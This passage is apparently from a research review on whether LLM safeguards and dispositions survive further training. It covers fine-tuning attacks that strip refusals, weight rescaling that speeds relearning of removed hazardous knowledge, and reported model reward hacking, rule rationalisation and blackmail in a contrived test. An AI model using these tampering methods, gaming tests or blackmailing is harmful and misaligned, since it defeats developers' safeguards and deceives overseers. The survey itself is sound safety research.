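An average across attacks overstates how well a safeguard works, because a real attacker would try several attacks and keep the best result. Some of the attacks in the average were weak, such as those that trained only on harmless text. TAR held up less consistently against LoRA attacks and some unfamiliar learning rates. An intermediate version failed badly against attacks that combined harmless and hazardous text, which raised its biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. After the team added these attacks to the inner loop, the figure fell to 29.7%. Developers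 can therefore patch a weakness they know about, but an attacker can look for others.

When TAR did resist an attack, the attacked model usually lost much of its general knowledge too. This is acceptable to the defender, since a broken model is no use to the attacker. But because TAR works partly by making tampering destructive, a harmless user whose data contained some hazardous material could also end up with a damaged model. Gentle fine-tuning on economics text did not cause this damage, and raised the biosecurity model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous knowledge rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

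The version for refusals was much less successful. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Before any attack, the prompts succeeded more often against the TAR model (31.4% against 14.7%), and it scored lower on conversational ability (6.3 out of 10 against 8.1).

### The first independent test

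The TAR paper originally made a much stronger claim, reporting resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR along with RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's representations of harmful answers towards random noise. The RepNoise paper had reported that the defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

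Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise and TAR mostly with attacks that the two defenses were claimed to withstand. For RepNoise, they reran the original test with the same model, code and settings, except that they shuffled the training data, which the original code had always presented in the same order. They ran the attack five times with different random seeds, and repeated the TAR tests in a similar way. Changing the seed was sometimes enough to make either defense fail.

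Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the problem and found a cause. A software library had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks used data orders that had also occurred in TAR's training. After fixing this, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run, then varied between runs. They also found that their data for preserving ordinary abilities contained a lot of the material they wanted the model to forget, which had left the model vulnerable to attacks that used only prompts. They retrained the models and now claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

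Qi and colleagues found that small changes other than shuffling could also alter results drastically: a different implementation of the same attack, slightly different fine-tuning settings, or a different format for the test questions. They also caution that WMDP accuracy is sometimes unrelated to whether a model has lost the knowledge. A low score could mean that the model no longer handles multiple-choice questions properly, which would make some of TAR's results look better than they are.

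These tests show that TAR's developers couldn't have known from their own evaluation how well it worked, although that evaluation was more extensive than most. Much of the trouble came from choices that nobody would normally consider part of an attack, such as the order of the examples. The tests don't show that TAR is useless.

### TamperBench

Independent tests of single defenses are hard to compare because each team uses its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to apply one protocol to every model. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. These included harmless fine-tuning, several types of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack on internal representations. For nearly every pair of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result among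 those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, by at most 10%.

StrongREJECT scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model answered a harmful request and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each of the 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. In 14 of them, the highest score came from a kind of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests framed like jailbreak prompts.

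All five defended models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and in each case the defense's own developers had released the weights. Besides TAR, they were:

- ReFAT, which simulates the removal of the model's internal refusal signal during training
- RR (representation rerouting, also known as circuit breakers), which disrupts the model's processing of harmful content
- CRL, which extends RR by training harmful and harmless content to have distinct representations
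- LAT, which trains the model while an adversary perturbs its activations

| Model | Worst-case harmfulness | Refusals after malicious tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 0.88 | 10% | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 38% | about 18% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 9% to 13% | about 45% |
| ReFAT, RR and LAT | above 0.74 | 9% to 13% | at least 40% |

TAR was the only defense that clearly preserved refusals, but the model lost a very large amount of ability. Part of that loss was due to format, since the TAR model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers. But even when a judge model graded the answers by their meaning, the score was only 24%. The loss was several times larger than TamperBench allows when an undefended model is attacked.

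The benefit depends on the judge. With a second, smaller judge model, TAR's average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This gap is much bigger than the gap between the worst-case scores, although it compares averages rather than maximums.

TamperBench is also a somewhat unfair test of these defenses. It measures refusals, while TAR's best results concerned hazardous knowledge. CRL's developers designed it to withstand attacks through prompts and internal activations, not fine-tuning, so its failure on TamperBench is little evidence of how well it resists the attacks it was designed for.

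Defenses also failed on weights other than those their developers had released. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses to three 8-billion-parameter models. Four of the seven left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models to below-chance accuracy on MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions without preventing much harm. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

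Larger models didn't resist better in the few tests the team ran. After harmful LoRA training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller Qwen3 model.

### Does ordinary post-training add any resistance?

TamperBench also compares base models, which have had little or no post-training, with the chat models built from them. The next table gives average harmfulness after malicious attacks, as scored by the smaller judge. The main judge's scores for base and chat models differ in the same directions, but usually by less.

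| Family and size | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

After malicious tampering, Llama-3's post-trained models were more harmful than its base models, while Qwen3's were less harmful. The refusal rates offer only slight support for the idea that Qwen's post-training makes refusals more durable. After tampering, Qwen3-4B refused 15% of the time and its base model 9%. At 8 billion parameters, the figures were 11% and 10%. Much of the difference in harmfulness between Qwen3's post-trained and base models came from the quality of the harmful answers, which were less specific and less convincing in the post-trained models.

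Answer quality seems to explain the Llama pattern too. The 8-billion-parameter base and chat models both refused 10% of the time after tampering, but the chat model gave slightly more detailed and persuasive answers. Its instruction-following training had apparently survived, which made it more useful to an attacker.

Comparing a tampered chat model's refusal rate with that of an equally tampered base model, which never had the post-training, roughly shows how well the chat model's refusals survived. The chat models don't refuse noticeably more often than the base models, except perhaps the smaller Qwen models. This is good evidence that ordinary refusals are fragile under targeted training, even though other skills from the same post-training remained.

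### Thousands of steps or several hundred?

The history of TAR's headline number fits a wider pattern. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on such safeguards. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the finding, papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning steps, while tests by other teams show that state-of-the-art defenses resist several hundred.

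In the comparison by Tamirisa and colleagues, an attacker needed fewer than 20 steps against LLMU to reach the range of loss at which hazardous knowledge returns, and several hundred against TAR. So TAR still seems to have extended the life of a safeguard by more than a factor of ten, at least against attacks similar to those in its training.

The gap can arise even when developers test in good faith. They choose their test attacks while they are still improving the defense, and naturally keep working until it passes. Tamirisa and colleagues say they added some attacks because those had broken earlier versions. An outside attacker chooses after seeing the finished model, so a defense can withstand every attack its developers tried and still fail against the next one.

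Step counts are also hard to compare because studies use different learning rates and batch sizes. A less obvious factor is how the model's weights happen to represent what it computes.

### Does removing the information guarantee resistance?

One common explanation for these failures is that safeguards suppress a capability without removing the underlying information. If so, removing the information completely should fix them, either by filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data or by better unlearning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that even complete removal wouldn't guarantee that an attack is slow. Rosati also led the team that developed RepNoise, a safeguard designed to resist fine-tuning by removing information about harmful representations.

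They begin by defining attack time. Fix an attack, including its data and optimizer, and let θ_t be the weights after t updates. The attack time is

τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε,

where L is the attacker's loss, ε is the loss at which the attack counts as successful, and E averages over the attack's randomness. If the attack never succeeds, τ is infinite. To certify resistance, a developer would measure some property of the released model and derive from it a number of steps that every attack in a stated class must take. The question is whether "contains no information about the hazardous task" could be that property.

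The counterexample is a model with one weight, a. Let the input X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the correct answer Y equal X, and let the model's output be aX, released with a = 0. The output is then always 0, so no decoder could extract any information about the answer from it. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives a = 1 and a loss of zero, so the attack time is one step, the shortest possible.

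A small variation shows that the same property is also compatible with perfect resistance. If the output is abX, the settings a = 0, b = 1 and a = 0, b = 0 both give an output of 0 and so contain equally little information. One gradient step recovers the task from the first setting, but gradient descent never moves from the second because both gradients are zero. Attack time can differ between them because it depends on how the released model's computation changes when the weights change, while information describes only the computation itself.

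The same reasoning applies when the model retains all the information. Two models can give the same output for every input but change at very different speeds during training. In the two-weight model, a small gradient step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 when a = b = 1 and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the function is the same. An attacker who can switch to a faster representation before training will do so, so any guarantee has to hold for the fastest representation the attacker can reach.

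Rosati and colleagues tested the tamper resistance of two 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, one pretrained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. After 293 fine-tuning updates on biosecurity questions, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of the training questions correctly and the filtered model 58.5%. Rescaling the filtered model before fine-tuning, which took little compute and left its outputs unchanged, raised its score after fine-tuning to 69.3%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it recover more slowly than the filtered model did without rescaling. The team concludes that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance after accounting for representation.

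That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. On questions outside the attack data, which are the better test of recovered knowledge, the filtered model scored 45.3% without rescaling and 54.0% with it, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. Rescaling closed a little over half the gap. The main results also compare the accelerated filtered model with an unfiltered one that was unchanged or slowed down, whereas a fair comparison would let the attacker speed up both. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent with three random seeds, and using Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight, could well change the speedup.

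The mathematical result doesn't depend on those runs, and it is narrower. It rules out a guarantee based on information alone. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack, and one of their smaller experiments suggests this too. A tiny language model needed about 252 steps to relearn a task after they had scrubbed it from the weights, while a model that had never learned the task needed about 75. In a single run, a rescaling then cut the steps the scrubbed model needed from 280 to 25. The scrubbing had created an obstacle to that particular attack, but the attacker could get around most of it with almost no effort.

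### Is raising the attacker's cost enough?

Researchers working on these defenses don't expect a guarantee. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning onerous enough. Tamirisa and colleagues call tamper resistance a supplement to other measures and accept that attackers can eventually get past it. On this view, the failure of every defense in TamperBench is not a serious objection, because the relevant measure is how much effort an attack takes.

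Qi and colleagues compare these safeguards to physical safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time without implying that the safe is unbreakable.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards can upload the result, and others can then use it without repeating the attack. The developer can't recall the original model either. The relevant measure is therefore the effort the most capable and determined attacker needs to succeed once, so a modest increase in that effort is less valuable than it sounds. TAR's increase is small compared with the effort of building the safeguard, which took roughly 48,000 simulated attack steps (750 cycles of 64), about a hundred times as many as the 500-step attacks it withstands on average.

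TAR also makes the model worse for honest users, since the biosecurity model scores 12.6 points lower on general knowledge. If a developer is mainly concerned about serious attackers, a few hundred steps of resistance to fine-tuning don't justify that loss.

A claim that an attack requires at least a certain amount of resources also needs its own evidence. It must hold for every successful attack, including those that use preparation requiring few resources, such as rescaling. Developers can't currently prove such a minimum. The closest practical substitute is to report the best result that independent testers achieved with a stated budget, and TamperBench's 40 trials are a small budget.

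The argument that safeguards are useful because they make attacks harder is stronger when the attacker is careless or constrained. Hossain and colleagues tried a weakened attack with at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. They tuned two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, against this attack, then searched again for the best weak attack on each defended model. Booster, which reduces how much a single step of harmful training would help an attacker, lowered harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, every configuration still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

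A company that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights private can impose limits like these, because it controls the number of steps and can screen the data. The same protection would help someone who fine-tunes an open model without noticing a few harmful examples in the data. For those users, a defense that lasts 64 steps could be worth having, provided it reduces the model's abilities much less than TAR does.

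## Do values and dispositions survive further post-training?

Most of what a model learns in post-training is more ordinary than the deliberately planted backdoors and tamper-resistant safeguards discussed earlier. A model may lean towards one side on immigration, act too quickly on a user's files, or avoid certain subjects. These tendencies appear without an artificial trigger, and nobody has specially hardened them against removal. Developers often train models further for unrelated reasons, so it matters whether these tendencies last.

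### Measuring a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked what happens to political and moral stances during post-training. They started from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots and selected 550 questions that call for a judgment, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty.

The model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates within each topic. A model's value on immigration is therefore three probabilities that add up to one. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. The method measures what a model says when someone asks for its view, which may differ from how it acts.

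The team applied full-weight SFT to four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen3. They used two datasets whose responses tend to take different stances. In WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, about 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, often because the chatbot declined to take a side. In Alpaca, 67% were supportive.

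The models quickly picked up these leanings. After SFT on WildChat, the smallest Llama was 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and almost all of that change came in the first tenth of training. After SFT on Alpaca, its neutral answers barely increased, while its supportive answers rose by 15 points.

### Preference optimization on popular datasets

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models further with PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that trains the model to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin, without comparing the model to its starting point. They used two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They concluded that this training caused "minimal to no" drift in values.

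That description is a little too strong, because most of the change from SFT survived but some of it clearly didn't. On immigration, training on UltraFeedback lowered the probability of a neutral answer by 10 points with PPO, 12 with DPO and 17 with SimPO. These figures seem to describe the same small Llama that had gained 38 points from SFT. If so, it kept about 74%, 68% and 55% of that gain, respectively. On climate action, SimPO raised support by 27 points.

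The researchers' explanation is that the two responses in a pair usually take much the same stance. They differ more in length, tone or style. The gradient rule from earlier shows why such pairs have little effect. Let b be a score for how strongly the model supports immigration. A small DPO step changes it by roughly

Δb ≈ c [∇b·∇log p(preferred) − ∇b·∇log p(rejected)],

where c is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and on how well the model already separates the pair. If both responses support immigration to the same degree, the two terms are likely to be similar and mostly cancel out. The model can then learn a great deal about style while its stance hardly moves.

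### Preference pairs with opposite values

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs whose two responses differed sharply in values. For each of 9,453 prompts on the same topics, they had another model write one response supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled the supportive response as preferred in half of the experiments and the opposing response as preferred in the other half.

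The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely the smallest Llama became to take the preferred stance. The model had first gone through SFT on WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
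| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

DPO changed the values a lot. The researchers say that DPO shifts a model only partway when the preferred stance conflicts with what SFT taught it. That fits the results for immigration but not for abortion, where the share of answers opposing it rose by 90 points, so the model ended up opposing abortion in at least 90% of its answers.

DPO had moved the same stances much less with UltraFeedback, which has over six times as many pairs. This difference supports the view that the values learned in SFT survived DPO on UltraFeedback because that dataset provided little training signal against them.

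The differences between the three algorithms are harder to interpret because Bhatia and colleagues trained with DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and with PPO and SimPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷, 20 times lower. They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for departing from the SFT model, and SimPO's modest effect to its fixed margin, which leaves little to learn once the model has reached it. But when support was the preferred stance, SimPO took at least 90% of the run to bring support close to its peak on five of the 11 topics, so a longer run or a higher rate might well have moved those values further.

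PPO can change values too. In the models that had SFT on Alpaca, PPO on pairs favoring opposition to immigration raised that opposition by 37 points, more than DPO did. (The paper prints identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model here, probably by mistake, so it isn't clear which model the figures describe.) PPO's penalty applied to both the Alpaca and WildChat models, so it can't fully explain why the WildChat model barely changed.

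### Weak pressure and resistance

The popular preference datasets cover the same contested topics but do little to oppose the model's existing values. A value that persists through this training may therefore not resist training that opposes it. The same model lost its stance on abortion almost completely when DPO trained against it.

To claim that a behavior resists later training, researchers need evidence that the training could have changed it. They can measure how much the training examples conflict with the behavior, as Bhatia and colleagues did for stances, or run a positive control, applying the same method at the same learning rate to data that clearly opposes the behavior. If the behavior survives the ordinary data but disappears in the control, the ordinary data was too weak to test resistance. If it survives both, and the control data changes other models, resistance becomes a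 reasonable explanation.

In some experiments, models reportedly acted during training to keep their earlier values, which would be a much stronger form of resistance. The persistence reported in *Value Drifts* doesn't require such behavior, because training data with little disagreement about values would produce the same result in a model with no tendency to protect its values.

The same caution applies to the safety of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to make four open models act more safely in simulated tasks, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. He then used DPO again to make them more helpful, and found that 84% of the safety gain remained. He defined persistence as

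(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) ÷ (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

This differs slightly from retention, which would use the model before either stage as the baseline. If helpfulness training alone made the models less safe, retention would be somewhat below 84%.

Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo the safety training, as it often does in chat. But in his training data, the helpfulness of an agent's actions had almost no correlation with their safety (R² = 0.01), so training the models to prefer the more helpful example did little to consistently push them away from safe behavior. DPO also discouraged the models from moving far from their safety-trained versions. Ordinary helpfulness training can therefore leave safe habits in place, though in this case it put only fairly gentle pressure on them.

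### What persisted in Gemini

Evidence from a commercial model supports the same conclusion. In June 2026, Josh Engels and colleagues reported in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT. They trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on only the SFT data, then compared the results with the finished models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

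The two versions scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, choices in ethical dilemmas, signs that the model knew it was being tested, and cheating on a programming problem. The team also compared how the models responded to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The later stages therefore seem to have left these properties roughly as SFT had set them, including some that a developer would want to change.

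The comparison covers models that people use, which is rare in this literature. But the post gives no scores for the pretrained models before SFT, so readers can't calculate retention or tell how much SFT contributed. It also doesn't show how much training pressure the later stages applied to any of these properties. One reader suggested that Google's safety reinforcement learning might be ineffective. The team warns against applying the result to other model families and expects it may change in future versions of Gemini.

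Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that deleting the SFT examples that appear to teach a bad property often works surprisingly badly as a way to remove it. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model sometimes used blackmail in a contrived test and often doubted that the year was 2026. Both behaviors were much weaker when the answers to the same prompts came from other companies' models.

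About 540 of the prompts involved roleplay. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's eliminated the blackmail, but deleting the prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to everything else hardly changed the blackmail rate. The experiment involved a single round of SFT, so it didn't test whether the behavior persists through later training. Still, it suggests that a disposition can come from many examples that don't visibly display it, and that removing the obvious examples is much less effective than training on better responses to them.

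### When training rewards the opposite behavior

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, applied much stronger pressure by using reinforcement learning to reward a model for breaking a rule they had trained it to follow. They first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a short constitution with five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and prefer the United States. This training used synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded answers in line with the constitution.

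In one experiment, researchers rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in this form, up from 8%. The models trained on a constitution reached 60% at that point, but after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

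So the character training only delayed the effects of further training. The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the delay, because training with a constitution that left it out produced about as much delay.

The models could still recall their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning before the answer included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. The figure for the original model's harmful answers was 34%. A model can evidently still recall a rule after it has stopped following it, so asking a model about its values is a poor way to check whether they have survived.

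Behavior persisted better when the new reward didn't oppose it. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, and after the mathematics experiment the models lied hardly any more than before, while the original model lied more. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found that character training persisted because their later reinforcement learning never rewarded the opposite behavior. But the preference for the United States often eroded even when nothing in the later training opposed it.

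These results come from one 20-billion-parameter model, trained with LoRA at every stage. The Redwood Research study found that LoRA makes backdoors less durable. If the same is true of values, a constitution installed with full-weight training might last longer than the ones tested here.

### Safety training in chat and misbehavior in agents

A disposition can also survive because safety training doesn't cover the situations where it appears. For example, a developer might train a model on conversations about harmful requests, while its worst behavior appears in long programming tasks.

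One such habit is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that recognizes the tests. A developer can cause it unintentionally, because reinforcement learning in a flawed programming environment rewards any trick that passes the tests. Learning to hack may also make a model misaligned in other ways. In the experiments in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), only the models that learned to hack became more misaligned on other evaluations.

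Khursheed and colleagues tested whether chat-style training could limit reward hacking. They trained gpt-oss-20b and two of their character-trained models in programming environments that allowed cheating. On new tasks that no honest solution could pass, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. In another version, about a quarter of the training consisted of single-turn questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, and a judge rewarded good answers. The models still cheated just as much when programming.

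After the programming training, the character-trained models still cheated only about half as often as the original on simple written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting certain words. A developer who tested only these short tasks would have been much too optimistic about how the models behaved when programming.

This was a demanding test of chat training, because the programming environments were rewarding cheating at the same time. A separate round of safety training afterwards might work better, and the researchers say that more chat training might too. After either kind of training, Khursheed and colleagues also saw almost none of the broader misalignment described in *Shallow Beliefs*.

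Plaut's starting models give some further evidence of the gap. The companies that released them had already trained them for safety, yet all four scored poorly as agents. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering the information they needed. Both studies show that good behavior in chat need not carry over to work with tools. But neither first gave a model a misaligned disposition and then put it through a separate round of chat safety training, so neither shows how much of the disposition would remain.

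A habit that appears only when a model works as an agent resembles a backdoor triggered by tool use, so training on chat alone can miss it. The differences from a planted backdoor mostly help the defender. An attacker can choose an obscure phrase as the trigger, while a developer knows that customers will use the model as an agent and can add such tasks to the safety training. The habit will also appear often in normal use, so testers have a good chance of finding it. If they miss it, however, it will do more harm because it appears so often, and no attacker is needed to set it off. It may also be difficult to tell which feature of agentic work triggers the habit. If the trigger is the length of the task, safety training on short examples could miss it again.

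### Censorship that ordinary fine-tuning weakens

Some dispositions fade under unrelated later training. Developers can lose good ones this way, though de la Fuente and Conmy found that one good disposition survived harmless SFT better after midtraining. Many users would welcome the loss of others, such as censorship in Chinese models.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two Qwen3 models that often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or make false claims about them. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the relevant knowledge. The researchers selected 90 test questions from 960 generated by GPT-5.2, and scored answers for accuracy and for how many of about 1,500 established facts they mentioned or contradicted.

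The researchers found that LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to Chinese politics, made the answers more truthful. Fine-tuning on examples of general honesty worked better. In the smaller model, it raised the share of facts they could recover using ten answers per question from 26% to 73%. But no method they tried eliminated false answers.

Later training doesn't always erase censorship. When the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones written by DeepSeek, a model from another Chinese company, the fine-tuned model became less honest than before. The content or style of the answers must have mattered, even though the questions had nothing to do with censored subjects. DeepSeek's models censor the same subjects, so the fine-tuned model may have picked up some of their caution, much as Gemini 3 Flash picked up habits from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers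 didn't test this explanation.

The choice of questions may also make the censorship look weaker than it is. The team favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. The models were already inconsistent on the chosen questions, so a small intervention could change the outcome. The developers' training data isn't available, so there is also no measurement from before the censorship with which to calculate retention.

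The censorship training was itself a round of later training, and it suppressed truthful answers in ordinary chats without removing what the models had learned before. Prompting them without the usual chat format, as if they were completing a document, brought out many of the facts they normally withheld. This also worked on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1.

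## Is it the stage of training that matters, or what the later training targets?

Censored models can still produce facts from pretraining when someone prompts them without the usual chat format. Results like this suggest that what a model learns early is hard to remove. Other results suggest that removal depends instead on what the later training targets. A small Llama model largely kept its political stances after training on ordinary preference data, but lost its stance on abortion when the preferred answers opposed it.

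The stage hypothesis is that behaviors survive later training if the model learned them in pretraining or midtraining, but not if it learned them in post-training. The targeting hypothesis is that a behavior disappears under training that targets it and survives all other training, regardless of when the model learned it. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| | Untargeted later training | Targeted later training |
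|---|---|---|
| Installed early | Stage: survives. Targeting: survives. | Stage: survives. Targeting: lost. |
| Installed late | Stage: lost. Targeting: survives. | Stage: lost. Targeting: lost. |

The two hypotheses make different predictions only for early behaviors under targeted training and late behaviors under untargeted training. Results for early behaviors under untargeted training or late behaviors under targeted training therefore can't show which hypothesis is right.

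Neither hypothesis is true in this strict form. Ordinary SFT left four of the five Llama backdoors largely in place, which contradicts the stage hypothesis. Training on 100 everyday examples removed most of the refusals from two chat models, although the targeting hypothesis predicts that they would survive. It is more plausible that behaviors learned at an earlier stage survive the same later training better, and that among behaviors learned at the same stage, later training removes more of those it targets. These weaker versions could both be true. To find out whether stage or targeting makes the larger difference, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

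### Mixing post-training data into pretraining

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) directly varied the stage at which models were first trained on the post-training data. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on text about chemistry. For some models, they also mixed part of the music data into the pretraining text.

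In one experiment, models that had seen different amounts of music text in pretraining were each trained on music data until they stopped improving. They then predicted music text about equally well. After later fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music text in pretraining predicted it better. Performance just after post-training therefore didn't show how much a model would later forget.

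The models with early exposure had also seen the music data more often, so the team ran another experiment in which models saw that data exactly once, and any text moved into pretraining was removed from post-training. Moving more of it made the models worse at music just after post-training, but better after the chemistry fine-tuning. The amount of music data can't explain this result.

Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to split the data between pretraining and post-training. They also report that performance after the chemistry fine-tuning kept improving as they moved more data into pretraining. If so, a developer who cared only about performance after the fine-tuning would skip the music post-training. Splitting the data is best only for someone who also values performance before the fine-tuning.

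Early exposure also gave better trade-offs in three other pipelines that included instruction data, and in models with 1 billion parameters. But the later training was untargeted in every case, so the study provides no evidence about the right-hand column of the table. It also measures how well models predict text, an ability that may not respond to later training the way a refusal or a backdoor does.

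Mixing also spreads the music data thinly among web text on many subjects, while post-training presents it in one block. Two other changes suggest that how a model learns something matters as well as when. Adding 1% web text to the post-training data helped the music or instruction ability survive later training, though the benefit was weaker in the larger models. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also helped.

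### Why early exposure might help

Feng and colleagues explain their result with a two-layer linear network, whose features they can analyze one at a time. In a simplified version, the strength of a feature is ab, the product of one weight from each layer. Let t be the strength that the current task calls for, and v the amount by which the feature varies in the current training data. The loss is ½v(ab − t)², and its gradients are

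∂L/∂a = v(ab − t)b and ∂L/∂b = v(ab − t)a.

If v is 0, both gradients are zero and the feature doesn't change. If a and b are both 0, the gradients are also zero, so training can't develop the feature, however useful it would be.

Suppose that some features occur only in music text. Pretraining on web text alone leaves them at zero, and post-training can't develop them, so it has to improve the model's predictions by adjusting features that music shares with other subjects, which the chemistry fine-tuning then readjusts. A model that sees some music in pretraining develops the music-only features early. Chemistry text has v = 0 for these features, so fine-tuning on it doesn't change them.

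A small share of music in the pretraining data can be enough for a linear network to learn the features that music uses. Linear networks learn strong features first, and pretraining ends before they learn the weakest. A feature's effective strength is its strength multiplied by the share of data that uses it. A feature of strength 50 in 1% of the data has an effective strength of 0.5, so a network that learns everything above, say, 0.3 will learn it.

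This theory is too strong if taken literally. It implies that post-training can't teach a model to respond to anything entirely new, but researchers routinely use post-training to install backdoors with arbitrary triggers. Real networks don't start post-training with every unused feature at exactly zero.

Under the theory, early learning also has no special protection. The music features last because the chemistry data never uses them. If that data did use them and required a different strength, v would be positive and training would overwrite them. The stage matters only because it changes the gradient overlap between the behavior and the later training. Under targeted training, this theory makes the same prediction as the targeting hypothesis.

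### Midtraining followed by ordinary SFT

De la Fuente and Conmy compared two Qwen3-32B models that had learned a disposition, which is closer to the behaviors at issue. Both had trained on answers Claude wrote in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence, which made them less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. One, the midtrained model, had first trained on synthetic documents. During later SFT on everyday prompts, it lost at most 39% of the installed change, compared with 88% for the other model.

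The midtrained model received more training as well as earlier training, so this result doesn't clearly support the stage hypothesis. In one Anthropic test of the method, the documents alone came to 41 million tokens.

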